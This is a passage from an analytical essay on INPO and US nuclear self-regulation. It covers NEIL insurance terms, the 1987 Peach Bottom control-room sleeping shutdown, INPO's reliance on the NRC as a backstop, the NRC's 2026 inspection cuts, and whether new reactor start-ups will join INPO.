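A utility's directors and shareholders usually can't judge how well it runs a reactor, but the other executives in that room can, and an accident at the weakest plant would hurt them too. The meeting also gives chief executives a strong reason to keep track of their own plants. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at the company's two Cook reactors, but was less clear about units 4 and 5 at Conesville, a coal plant. This is only one executive's impression, but the comparison is useful because he was responsible for both plants.

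### The insurer

NEIL, the operators' own property insurer, charges plants with top INPO grades less than plants with lower grades. In the 1980s INPO sent NEIL full inspection reports. By 2010 NEIL no longer received copies, but it could visit INPO's office at least once a year to see the grades.

The detailed terms appear in *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Hyde, 2007), a letter that sent the NRC the insurance policies for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors. Its main policy, which ran from October 2006 to October 2007, had three conditions that bear on a badly run plant:

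- If INPO gave the plant a 5, the owner had to tell NEIL within seven days and pay any extra premium that resulted.
- If the NRC ordered a reactor to shut down, NEIL could suspend the plant's cover without notice.
- If INPO suspended or canceled the company's membership, and NEIL did not hear about it within five business days, the policy ended automatically.

The extra premium was probably the weakest of these threats. South Texas paid about $1.96 million that year for its first $500 million of coverage, so even double that premium would have been a small expense for a two-reactor plant. And by then INPO had not given any plant a 5 for well over a decade.

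Losing NEIL's cover would be much worse, because NRC rules require plant owners to carry property insurance and they have almost nowhere else to buy it. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), the rating agency AM Best says NEIL "essentially underwrites" all the property insurance of US nuclear utilities.

Suspension from INPO would not automatically leave a plant uninsured. An owner that promptly reported the suspension would stay insured until NEIL's board decided otherwise, though the board could cancel any policy with 60 days' notice. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would arrange equivalent oversight. As of 2010 no company had tried this, and *Changing Business as Usual* predicted that NEIL's board would quickly discuss dropping any company that did.

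NEIL's members have a financial reason to be strict with each other. If NEIL ran short of money after an accident elsewhere, South Texas could have owed up to ten times its premium, or $19.63 million, under the main policy alone. But because the utilities own NEIL, dropping a plant would still depend on the industry's willingness to punish one of its members.

### Directors, shutdown requests and suspension

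If a chief executive will not listen, INPO can go to the company's directors. By 1987 it was urging every chief executive to show the plant's grade to the utility's board or a board committee. INPO's board had also approved a procedure for asking a utility to shut down a plant, or not to restart one, if the plant lacked an adequate margin of safety. A utility could refuse, but it would have had to explain its refusal if the NRC found out.

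INPO appears never to have suspended a member, since every licensed operator has belonged continuously. Suspension is probably more useful as a threat than as a remedy, because it could end INPO's inspections and assistance at the plant that most needed them.

### Peach Bottom: the early warnings

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had two working reactors. On 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history of the plant's problems in a letter to Robert Harrison, who chaired a special committee of the company's board. Austin, the company's president, sent the letter and its attachments to the NRC. Pate was making a case against the company's management, but readers can check much of his account against the attachments, which include INPO's notes from the time and a reply from the chief executive.

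In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance". They told Austin and Lee Everett, the chairman and chief executive, that managers were unwilling to confront people whose work fell short. Plant managers also believed that headquarters might overrule them if they enforced high standards.

INPO brought Peach Bottom's next inspection forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5, the lowest category. Its inspectors had recorded 431 shortcomings, 141 of which involved how people did their jobs. INPO had inspected 44 plants since its previous visit to Peach Bottom and had given only three others a 5.

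The company's managers came to the exit meeting on 7 January 1986 ready to challenge INPO's findings. They succeeded on four or five points, and the discussion then focused on those. Six days later, Pate wrote to Everett that the managers were using their knowledge to defend the status quo. Pate argued that even if a fifth of the 431 items were wrong, Peach Bottom would still have significantly more problems than most plants, and predicted that performance would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change.

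Everett replied that Pate had misread the company's response, and that the company had raised its objections to help INPO improve its inspections. But Everett accepted that the plant needed significant improvement, and promised not to rest until INPO rated it among the best.

In March 1986, operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power, during a startup. INPO had written to the industry about such errors in December 1983 and followed up with a fuller report in 1984. Peach Bottom's training coordinator had put the report on the operators' required reading list, but an engineer removed it. INPO's investigator concluded that poor training was not a major factor in the error, because the plant's courses covered the subject.

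A small INPO team returned in April and saw the problem in the control room. A technical adviser came up behind the operator of the running reactor and kicked them behind the knee, making their legs buckle. Another time, the adviser threw a pad of paper at the operator. Supervisors did not reprimand the adviser.

The NRC was reaching similar conclusions. In June 1986 it issued a report criticizing management's "defensive attitude", and in November its chairman met Everett privately to express concern. But when INPO inspected the plant in October, it saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4. This looks generous in hindsight, since the number of findings linked to or carried over from earlier inspections had fallen only from 26 in 1984 to 23.

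### The tip and the shutdown

In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the shifts and help make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's management, and when that did not help, they went to the NRC.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency received the information on 24 March 1987. A week later it ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already off for refueling. The NRC had found that control-room staff, including supervisors, had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, and that managers either knew and condoned this or should have known.

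*Changing Business as Usual* gives INPO too much credit here. It says that INPO's inspectors reported employees sleeping and that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the shutdown. Pate's letter doesn't support either claim. INPO had seen horseplay and staff reading unauthorized material, but Pate's chronology first mentions sleeping as the reason for the NRC's order, and Pate says the General Electric engineers reported it. The five months the NRC identified began around the time INPO was raising the plant's grade.

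It is not very surprising that INPO missed the sleeping, since operators are unlikely to nap while visiting inspectors are watching them. Even the NRC, which had inspectors based at the plant, needed a tip to find out about it.

### The appeal to the board

After the shutdown, Everett asked INPO for help, and Pate assembled a panel of four senior managers from other utilities and one INPO employee. In August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the panel. The plan put most of the blame on the plant and called for psychological assessments of the operators, a new code of conduct, and an inspector on every shift to watch them.

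The board's special committee asked Pate for a briefing. On 28 August Pate told the directors that the underlying problems lay at headquarters, where the approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. For example, plant employees had learned about a new drug-testing policy from a letter posted on site. The letter was from the company's head of personnel to the president of the employees' association, and it bypassed the managers who were supposed to be in charge. Pate also said that operators would have good reason to ask why their managers didn't need psychological screening too.

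On 14 September the company presented its case to the NRC's commissioners in public, and still attributed the problems mainly to the plant. The chairman, Lando Zech, repeatedly told the executives that the NRC needed to see results. Austin later told a member of the industry panel that this was roughly the reaction the company had expected. INPO inspected the plant again that month and put it back in the lowest category. When INPO presented its results in October, Everett asked, in effect, why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

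By December INPO was hearing that the misconduct was worse than management had said. It asked to see the company's internal investigation, and the company refused until Pate pressed Austin in a long telephone call. INPO's reviewer found a stack of interview records about seven inches thick but no written analysis. Witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and another when only one person was there while the reactors were running.

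Pate wrote to Harrison a month later. He called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but placed overall responsibility on corporate management. He pointed out that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager while apparently holding nobody at headquarters accountable. He enclosed copies for every director. In a separate letter to Everett, he asked the company to share the document with NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials.

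That request explains how the confidential letter reached the government. INPO had sent it only to the company's directors, although Three Mile Island Alert, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, describes it as a report that was "published". Austin wrote in a covering letter to the NRC, dated 29 January, that Pate had raised no new substantive issues.

Austin resigned on 3 February, five days later, and Everett retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert links both departures to INPO's criticism, and *Changing Business as Usual* also credits INPO with helping to remove the company's leaders. But the company was also under pressure from the state. Pennsylvania's governor had asked the NRC on 26 January for public hearings on the company's management, and in February state regulators ordered it to cut its rates by $37 million a year until the plant could restart.

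### Why two years of warnings were not enough

INPO correctly identified the plant's decline 27 months before the shutdown, and by January 1986 Pate had told the chief executive that the plant would not improve without a change at the top. NRC staff later reached a similar view, describing a lax "culture" in which people ignored problems or failed to notice them. INPO also persuaded directors to look beyond the operators. Other chief executives could see that they might now lose their jobs over a damning INPO report, which is why *Changing Business as Usual* treats the case as the moment when INPO gained real clout.

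But INPO's private criticism had failed for more than two years. Everett and Austin kept their jobs after the first rating of 5. NEIL had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's reports on the company, yet Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer. Only the NRC's shutdown order made the company's failings too expensive for the board to overlook. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million by April 1989, when the NRC allowed the plant to restart. The NRC's fine was $1.25 million, a record at the time but about half a percent of that total, so the agency had far more leverage from its power to keep the plant closed than from its power to fine the owner.

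INPO's discretion probably added to the delay. For two and a half years it took its complaints mainly to the executives it thought were responsible. In Pate's chronology, INPO first briefed the directors in August 1987, five months after the shutdown, and only because they asked. If Pate had written to every director in January 1986, when the plant got its first 5, the board might have acted before the NRC had to. But Everett chaired the board and the plant was still running, so the other directors would have had to believe INPO over their own managers.

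## The government regulator behind INPO

At Peach Bottom, INPO's warnings got results only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant. The NRC is INPO's backstop, a government agency that can step in when self-regulation fails. How much INPO depends on the NRC matters to anyone hoping to copy INPO. This may become clearer now that the NRC is cutting its inspections by more than a third.

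### How the two bodies share the work

The NRC and INPO have worked under written agreements since the start. In June 1981, Dircks told the commissioners that all parties had signed an agreement on sharing operating data (*Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*, 1981). The current version dates from December 2022. An earlier one, the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), shows how the arrangement works. It is not a contract, and the NRC can depart from it whenever its legal duties require, promising only to warn INPO first if practical.

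Most of the information flows from INPO to the NRC. Under the 2007 agreement, INPO supplied its reports on significant events, monthly operating figures and access to a database of equipment failures. The NRC mostly offered information it already published. INPO shares its plant inspection reports more cautiously, letting NRC staff read them at the plant or at INPO's office in Atlanta. An NRC observer can also join an INPO inspection if the utility agrees, though normally not in the observer's own region.

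The NRC agreed to let INPO pursue most of its own findings. The NRC would press a plant to act on a finding only if the problem posed a significant safety risk and the agency had no other reasonable way to do its job. This restraint makes sense because the threat of a federal fine would undermine the candor INPO relies on. The NRC also said it would avoid duplicating INPO's inspections as long as INPO's program kept working and the agency could review it properly.

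But the NRC cannot skip warning plants about a hazard solely because INPO has already warned them. INPO's warnings are confidential, so people outside the industry would never see them.

### Accredited training

The NRC relies on INPO most heavily for training. Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO, "so to speak". Legally, that authority still belongs to the NRC.

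In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training plant workers. In 1985 the agency endorsed INPO's accreditation program in a policy statement and held off writing its own rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, sued. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had wanted binding requirements, which the policy statement did not contain.

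The rule that the NRC then issued in 1993 is short. It covers nine groups of workers, including electricians and chemistry technicians, and tells plants how to design a course but not what to put in it:

1. Analyze the job.
2. Work out from that what a trainee has to learn.
3. Design and teach the course to meet those objectives.
4. Test whether trainees have mastered the material.
5. Revise the course in light of how they later perform at work.

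The NRC accepts accreditation as evidence that a training program complies, but it can still inspect the program. It also licenses reactor operators individually and requires them to pass an exam that meets its standards, which gives it its own check on control-room training. It has no such exam for electricians or chemistry technicians, so it depends more on accreditation for them.

### The fight over INPO's reports

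Documents given to a federal agency can become public, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request agency records. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, Public Citizen's nuclear campaign, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on events at plants. INPO had supplied them voluntarily, on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request under the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information, and the two sides were in court for years.

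Courts at the time followed a 1974 precedent that treated commercial information as confidential if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to get in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington kept that test for information that companies had to hand over. It voted seven to four to adopt an easier test for information they gave voluntarily. An agency could withhold such information if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met the easier test, so they stayed secret.

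The campaigners had objected that an agency and an industry could now keep documents secret by agreeing to treat them as voluntary submissions, even when the agency had the power to demand them. The court replied that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. That may be right as law, but it means the public can find out less as the NRC relies more on INPO. Retire Nine Mile One, a group of residents near the Nine Mile Point plant in New York, raised the same worry with the NRC, complaining that an industry body had become the watchdog and removed the public scrutiny the law guaranteed.

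The Supreme Court made secrecy easier to defend in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) by dropping the requirement to show competitive harm. The case began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual stores received in food stamps. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The 1992 test matters much less now because a similar rule protects information that companies are forced to provide.

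INPO's reports easily meet both conditions. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency must also foresee some harm from releasing a document before withholding it, and courts have not settled how much an agency must show in commercial cases. INPO would presumably argue that publication would make plant workers less candid.

### Why a threat can keep self-regulation honest

In *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997), Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees argue that self-regulation seldom works well alone when an industry's interests differ from the public's, and that it does better when a government agency is ready to intervene. INPO fits their argument. Fear of heavier regulation helped persuade utilities to create it, as Selby made clear in 1979, and the NRC's power to close plants gives executives a reason to listen to INPO's criticism.

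The NRC does not have to carry out the threat often. In the earlier illustration with invented figures, a firm lost $3 million a year by taking a precaution that was worthwhile for the industry. Suppose that skipping it could lead to a shutdown as expensive as Peach Bottom's, which cost about $250 million. The firm would do better to take the precaution if skipping it raised the annual probability of a shutdown by more than 1.2 percentage points. That probability depends on the NRC noticing the problem, so if fewer inspections halved its chance of doing so, they would also halve the firm's incentive.

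The NRC's legal powers are not enough. At Peach Bottom, it had all the powers it needed but could not use them until it got a tip.

### How a regulator can withdraw

Critics of the NRC say its reliance on industry weakens the threat that kept companies honest, because the regulator has an excuse to do less when companies appear to be policing themselves.

The watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO) made a broad version of this case in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* in the mid-1990s. The title comes from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO found that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring plants to change anything. It also counted 76 high-priority improvements still missing at one or more plants, with at least 62 plants lacking one or more of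 them.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agency might study a problem and reasonably conclude that no new rule is worthwhile. The missing improvements are harder to excuse, because they suggest that the NRC had often agreed on a remedy and then failed to make sure plants adopted it.

POGO also quotes a review by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The review found that the NRC rarely detected significant events before the plants did, and that plants had identified all 16 events the agency reported for 1993 first. The NRC replied that plant owners are responsible for running their plants safely, and that its inspections check whether they find and fix their own problems. This answer is partly fair, since people who work at a plant every day ought to notice trouble first. But relying on plants in this way leaves the agency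 poorly placed to catch a problem that managers know about and keep quiet.

The industry can also weaken the threat through Congress. According to The Nation, the Republican majority elected in 1994 moved to cut the NRC's staff by almost half, and a senator threatened its budget unless it went easier on the industry. By the late 1990s the NRC's fines had dropped markedly. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) gives a more sympathetic account, in which plant owners felt that detailed rules distracted them from the most important safety issues. Members of Congress then pressed for more objective measures of performance, which led in 2000 to the NRC's present inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process. Plants were improving over the same period, so fewer fines do not prove that the agency had become more lenient. In both accounts, Congress pushed the regulator in the direction the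 industry wanted.

### What the NRC decided in 2026

A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to look for improvements in its inspections, and an executive order from President Trump in May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In February 2026 the agency's top staff official proposed cutting inspection hours by 38 percent (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). A typical site with two reactors would go from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250.

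King's main justification was that plants had improved. The yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, while inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent. In *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell, one of the five commissioners, called the comparison of hours somewhat misleading because inspection hours had risen to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012 before coming down. The proposal would cut inspection hours by almost half from that peak.

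The commissioners approved the plan with some changes on 25 March, and security inspections followed in early April. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the reduction in security inspection at about 50 percent.

| What the NRC inspects | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 280 hours a year | 175 hours every three years |
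| How a plant finds and fixes problems | Four inspectors every two years | Two inspectors every three years, covering less |
| Cybersecurity | Every two years | Every three years |
| Response to a mock attack | The NRC leads the drill | The operator leads and the NRC observes, after a transition due by 2028 |

Engineering inspections take the steepest cut, at nearly 80 percent. They look for hidden equipment weaknesses that may not matter until an emergency. Staff had proposed keeping them annual, and both Crowell and Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, agreed, but the commission chose to hold them every three years. However, the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to abolish the team that checks how plants find and fix their own problems.

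The NRC will also record fewer minor violations in its public inspection reports. Plants still have to correct them, but some will now appear only in the plants' own records, so outsiders will have less evidence about how well each plant is run.

The NRC's commissioners have given its staff authority to revise the inspection system without a vote, unless a majority of commissioners decides that a change is important enough to need one. In September the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules. The overhaul would apply to existing plants as well as new ones, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). A week after the proposal, two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC what drop in performance would make it restore a requirement it had removed. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations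 Committee (2026), they counted 27 separate rulemakings under the executive order.

### A test of the backstop

The NRC's case for fewer inspections is partly circular. The agency cites the industry's good performance, but some of that performance may come from NRC inspections and from the influence they give INPO. Nobody has measured how much. Crowell argued that INPO's work should complement government inspection, not replace it. Marzano wrote that the cuts amount to "greater reliance on licensees" and asked for a review of the agreement with INPO.

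The commission agreed to that review, but *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) schedules it for after a wider assessment due in December 2028. The NRC will therefore have been doing less oversight for some time before it considers whether its agreement with INPO still makes sense. In the same decision, the commission tells staff to prepare inspectors for licensing work as the agency's resources shift from oversight to licensing. Crowell compared this shift to the preoccupation with licensing that the Kemeny commissioners had criticized.

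Supporters of the cuts have a reasonable defense. At least two inspectors will stay at every operating plant, and the NRC keeps its power to close one. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* adds that the agency could increase inspections again if safety declined significantly. That would work better for problems that show up in statistics, such as a rise in scrams, than for problems in how people behave, as at Peach Bottom. The NRC still finds such behavioral problems. In 2026 it wrote to the nuclear company Holtec after an inspection found what it calls a "chilled work environment", one in which workers are reluctant to raise safety concerns.

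Rebuilding the inspection program could also take time. Crowell doubted that a short course could turn licensing staff into good inspectors, or inspectors into good licensing staff. Some NRC offices were already short of inspectors. In its 2025 self-assessment, the NRC found seven resident offices less than 90 percent staffed, although staffing had improved from previous years.

New reactor companies may be the first to feel the effect of a weaker backstop. The NRC has not yet decided how it will oversee their plants, or whether it will station inspectors there. In April an adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework before knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Aalo said it would use INPO's best practices in the meantime.

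## A small membership that did not compete

A few dozen electric utilities founded INPO. They ran similar plants and sold power in separate territories. Many plants have since passed to companies that sell power in competitive markets. Dozens of companies, including Aalo, now hope to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. They compete with each other over designs, and INPO has never had to police a group like that.

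### What a small group can do

Olson's doubts about voluntary bodies in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) applied mainly to large groups, and he made an exception for small ones. If n members share a benefit equally, each gets 1/n of it, and a member will pay for it alone only if that share is worth more than the whole cost. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, so it would have to be worth more than $2.4 billion a year to the industry before an average member would pay for it alone, which seems unlikely.

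The members have to split the bill, and that works better when they can tell who isn't paying. If one of 22 equal members dropped out, the others' dues would rise by nearly 5 percent, and they would want to know why. With 735 equal members, the number of companies in Barnett and King's chemical industry sample, dues would rise by about 0.14 percent. Olson thought middle-sized groups could organize, even when no single member would pay for everything, because members would notice if someone stopped paying.

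Members of a small group also deal with each other repeatedly. Many reactors have licenses to run for 60 years, so an owner that neglects safety will probably still need the other utilities' inspectors, spare staff and insurance money decades later. Chief executives don't stay that long, but they see each other every year. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes one who told Rees that the annual reading of the grades was "management by embarrassment".

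But visibility also made INPO's inspection reports less candid. At first, INPO sent them to the whole industry, hoping to shame the weak plants. Rees read dozens of them and found them remarkably tactful, because chief executives were nervous about what a blunt report could do to them. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, so members saw each other's grades but not the criticism behind them.

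### How small, and how similar

The United States had about 70 working reactors in 1980, run by several dozen utilities. It now has 95 reactors, and INPO has 22 members. Most of the decline in the number of operators came from mergers and plant sales. Taylor and Wolak count 45 operators in 1995 and 25 by 2012. There were more owners than operators because many utilities held a share in a plant that another company ran. In 1991, 101 utilities owned at least part of a nuclear plant, and 87 did at the end of 1999. Many of these co-owners are INPO associate members.

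INPO therefore did its hardest early work, including the fight over Peach Bottom, when it had roughly twice as many operators as it has today. A few dozen members seems small enough for self-regulation to work.

Having fewer members may not always help. By 2012, ten companies owned more than 70 percent of U.S. nuclear capacity, and Exelon alone produced about a fifth of U.S. nuclear electricity. A company that size has a large stake in preventing accidents elsewhere, so it has more reason to support INPO. But INPO would probably find it harder to threaten a company that pays a large part of INPO's budget and lends it many inspectors.

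Nearly all the members ran water-cooled reactors, but the designs varied from one utility to the next. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1993 study by Lester and McCabe, which found that this variety and the scattered ownership of plants made American reactors less efficient. France, with standard designs and one owner for many plants, learned faster. INPO partly made up for the American disadvantage by passing lessons between companies that would otherwise have learned them separately.

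### Why sharing cost the utilities so little

In 1980 most utilities were regional monopolies. A household in Michigan could not switch to Duke Power in the Carolinas, so Duke lost no customers if it told a Michigan utility about a better way to maintain a pump. A carmaker, by contrast, could lose sales if it gave a rival its best production methods.

Price regulation also made safety spending easier. Government commissions set the price of electricity and generally let a utility recover any cost it had "prudently incurred". Suppose a utility with a million customers spent $10 million on a better control-room simulator. If its commission approved, it could recover the money by charging each customer an extra $10, perhaps over several years, and its shareholders would lose little or nothing.

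Taylor and Wolak see price regulation as another advantage. A regulated owner could not make large profits by running a reactor through a power shortage, so it had little to gain and a lot to lose by pushing a plant beyond its safe limits.

But guaranteed cost recovery also weakened the incentive to run a plant well, because an unplanned shutdown hurt shareholders less if customers paid for repairs and replacement power. Commissions could refuse to let utilities pass on such costs, as Pennsylvania's did after Peach Bottom closed, and some made good performance profitable. Under a 1988 agreement, California fixed the price of electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running cost, so the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, earned more when the plant ran more. Other states tried similar schemes, so some of INPO's members had a commercial reason to run their plants well even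 before they had competitors.

### What happened when plants were sold

Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, which sold electricity at wholesale market prices. Policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Profit margins could push an owner toward safety or away from it. Taylor and Wolak put a reactor's running cost at about $15 per megawatt-hour and average wholesale prices at $50 to $60. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes $40,000 an hour over its running cost. When Texas prices reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011, the same reactor would have made nearly $3 million an hour, as much as it normally makes in three days. An owner could be tempted to delay a shutdown for a worrying fault until prices fell. Taylor and Wolak are somewhat reassured that prices rarely spike everywhere at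 once, but the reassurance is limited because they also argue that one accident threatens every owner.

An owner in a competitive market has a strong reason to prevent incidents that close a plant, because it must bear the lost profit itself. A reactor that normally makes $40,000 an hour in profit loses about $29 million if it is shut for a month.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested which effect was stronger. Hausman used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the plants that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not. In an invented example, emergency shutdowns fall from ten a year to six at the sold plants and from ten to eight at the others. The estimated effect of the sales is then two fewer shutdowns a year, and the rest of the drop is attributed to a national trend. Hausman also adjusted for differences between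 plants, such as size and technology. The median sale took place in 2001.

Safety improved at the sold plants relative to the others. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC and fewer "initiating events", which are sudden malfunctions that interrupt a reactor's normal running. Their workers also received less radiation. This happened even though the plants ran more, which gave them more opportunities to go wrong. Davis and Wolfram found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

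The size of the improvement is doubtful. Hausman acknowledged that the estimates are noisy because such incidents are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered problems with its data and methods, and found much smaller effects. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect on initiating events was no longer statistically significant. Hausman published a reply, *Comment*, the same year. The safest reading is that the sales did no visible harm and may have helped a little.

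Even if the plant sales helped, competition may not have been the cause. Many buyers already ran other reactors, and a plant that joined a large fleet could use its new owner's procedures and experts. Regulated utilities could get some of the same benefit by merging.

Hausman's own caveats matter more for applying the result elsewhere. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophic accident, so the study assumes that plants with fewer small incidents are less likely to have one. The profit motive encourages safety only if a strong regulator will close an unsafe plant, which makes the result less reassuring now that the NRC is cutting its inspections. An owner about to retire a plant has less future profit to protect, so it might skip repairs.

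The study also did not measure how much the companies told each other. They all stayed in INPO, though, and the kind of competition they faced helps explain why. A reactor is so cheap to run that its owner can nearly always sell everything it produces, and buyers don't care which plant their electricity comes from. A company that helps another's reactor run better might lower the market price slightly, but it won't lose a customer. Know-how did acquire some commercial value. Exelon ran PSEG's reactors in New Jersey for a fee and advertised the "Exelon way" of operating a plant. That gave Exelon some reason to keep its methods to itself, but evidently not enough to leave INPO.

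### The reactor start-ups

New reactor companies compete much more directly, because each is trying to persuade investors and customers that its design is best. In August 2025 the Department of Energy chose 11 projects for a pilot program that lets companies test new reactors under the department's authority instead of an NRC license. The department aimed for at least three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, by 4 July 2026.

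In April 2026 Camacho asked nine companies in the pilot whether they planned to work with INPO. Only Natura Resources was already in INPO's supplier program, which is open to companies that design or build reactors and requires less commitment than membership. The table shows the companies' answers beside the start-ups listed in World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

| Company | Position on INPO in April 2026 | Reactor critical by 6 August? |
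|---|---|---|
| Natura Resources | Already in the supplier program | No |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier program as early as 2026 | Yes |
| Aalo Atomics | Too early to commit fully | Yes, 4 July |
| Deep Fission | Possible, but no commitment | No |
| Last Energy | Possible, but no commitment | No |
| Radiant Industries | Replied without saying | No |
| Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying | No |
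| Antares Nuclear | No reply | Yes, early June |
| Valar Atomics | No reply | Yes, June |

Four of Camacho's nine companies had started a reactor by August, and none of them was in the supplier program in April. A fifth pilot company, Deployable Energy, which was not among the nine, started one on 1 July. In November, POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) still put the number of designs started since June at five.

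These start-ups were a long way from running a power plant. The Department of Energy described Antares's and Aalo's tests as "zero-power," meaning that the reactor sustained a reaction but produced almost no heat. World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) used the same term for Valar's. Oklo's is a low-power test reactor. A core that has produced hardly any heat is much less dangerous than the one at Three Mile Island, so a company could reasonably run a test like this without INPO. A company selling electricity would find it harder to justify staying out.

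### Why they hesitate

Aalo was waiting for the NRC's decision on oversight, and it also questioned how well INPO's model would suit small reactors. Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho more bluntly that these companies want to make money and question anything that doesn't contribute directly to profit. Established utilities have seen INPO help reduce their shutdowns, but most of the newcomers have never built a reactor and may see INPO as more red tape.

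Reactor developers also have designs to protect. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, INPO's head of industry strategy, said that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements so that some developers could talk to it at all. Frontier AI developers also need that kind of secrecy, whereas INPO's founding utilities had little need for it.

Membership requires a lot from a small company. According to INPO's *New Nuclear*, members agree to carry out INPO's standards and help other members do the same. INPO expected to borrow 650 people for short assignments in 2025, or about 30 per member. A large utility can spare that many people more easily than a start-up.

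INPO's case for joining begins with shared fate, which Place says extends to the newcomers' plants. He also makes a financial argument, telling Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs a plant about $10 million. INPO's *Member Services* answers the objection about size by saying that INPO's programs can adapt to any scale or technology. INPO has some evidence for this, since its staff helped bring a gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay in China into operation. Place also points out that new plants, like existing ones, will have pumps, turbines and people who make mistakes.

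The argument from shared fate is weaker for a start-up than for a utility. A company that owns ten working reactors could lose billions of dollars if another company's accident turned the public against nuclear power. A start-up with one test reactor can lose only what its investors have put in, and it may need to move fast to survive. The established owners therefore have more to lose from a start-up's accident than a start-up has to lose from theirs, and they can't make the start-ups join.

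INPO has made progress with new reactor companies more broadly. By April, its supplier program included 11 reactor vendors, and INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies and begun talking to another five. TerraPower became a full member in July. It was already in the supplier program and was not one of the nine pilot companies, none of which appears to have become a member since.

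Some of them may have to deal with INPO once they go commercial. Place says that a company licensed under the NRC's established rules (Parts 50 and 52) must meet the agency's training requirements, and INPO runs the only independent program that the NRC recognizes for accrediting that training. Insurers may also press them to work with INPO. The pilot reactors don't need an NRC license while they remain under the Department of Energy, and in January INPO had not decided what role it would play there.

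## Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

INPO's case to the start-ups rests on its record with the older plants. Compared with 1980, those plants have far fewer unplanned shutdowns, produce much more electricity and expose their workers to less radiation. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody has been able to measure how much, because the NRC tightened its own oversight in the same years and every utility joined INPO at about the same time.

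### How much the plants improved

The table uses four common measures. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce if it always ran at full power. Collective radiation dose, measured in person-rem, is the sum of individual doses, so ten workers who each receive 0.1 rem have a collective dose of 1 person-rem.

| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
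| Automatic scrams per reactor per year | About 7 in the 1980s | About 0.3 from 2011 to mid-2026 |
| Capacity factor | 63% at a typical plant in the 1980s | 93% in 2024 |
| Workers' collective dose per reactor | 203 person-rem in 1994 | 53 person-rem in 2024 |
| Near misses the NRC calls "significant", nationwide | 17 from the 1979 accident to the end of 1989 | None from 2003 to 2023 |

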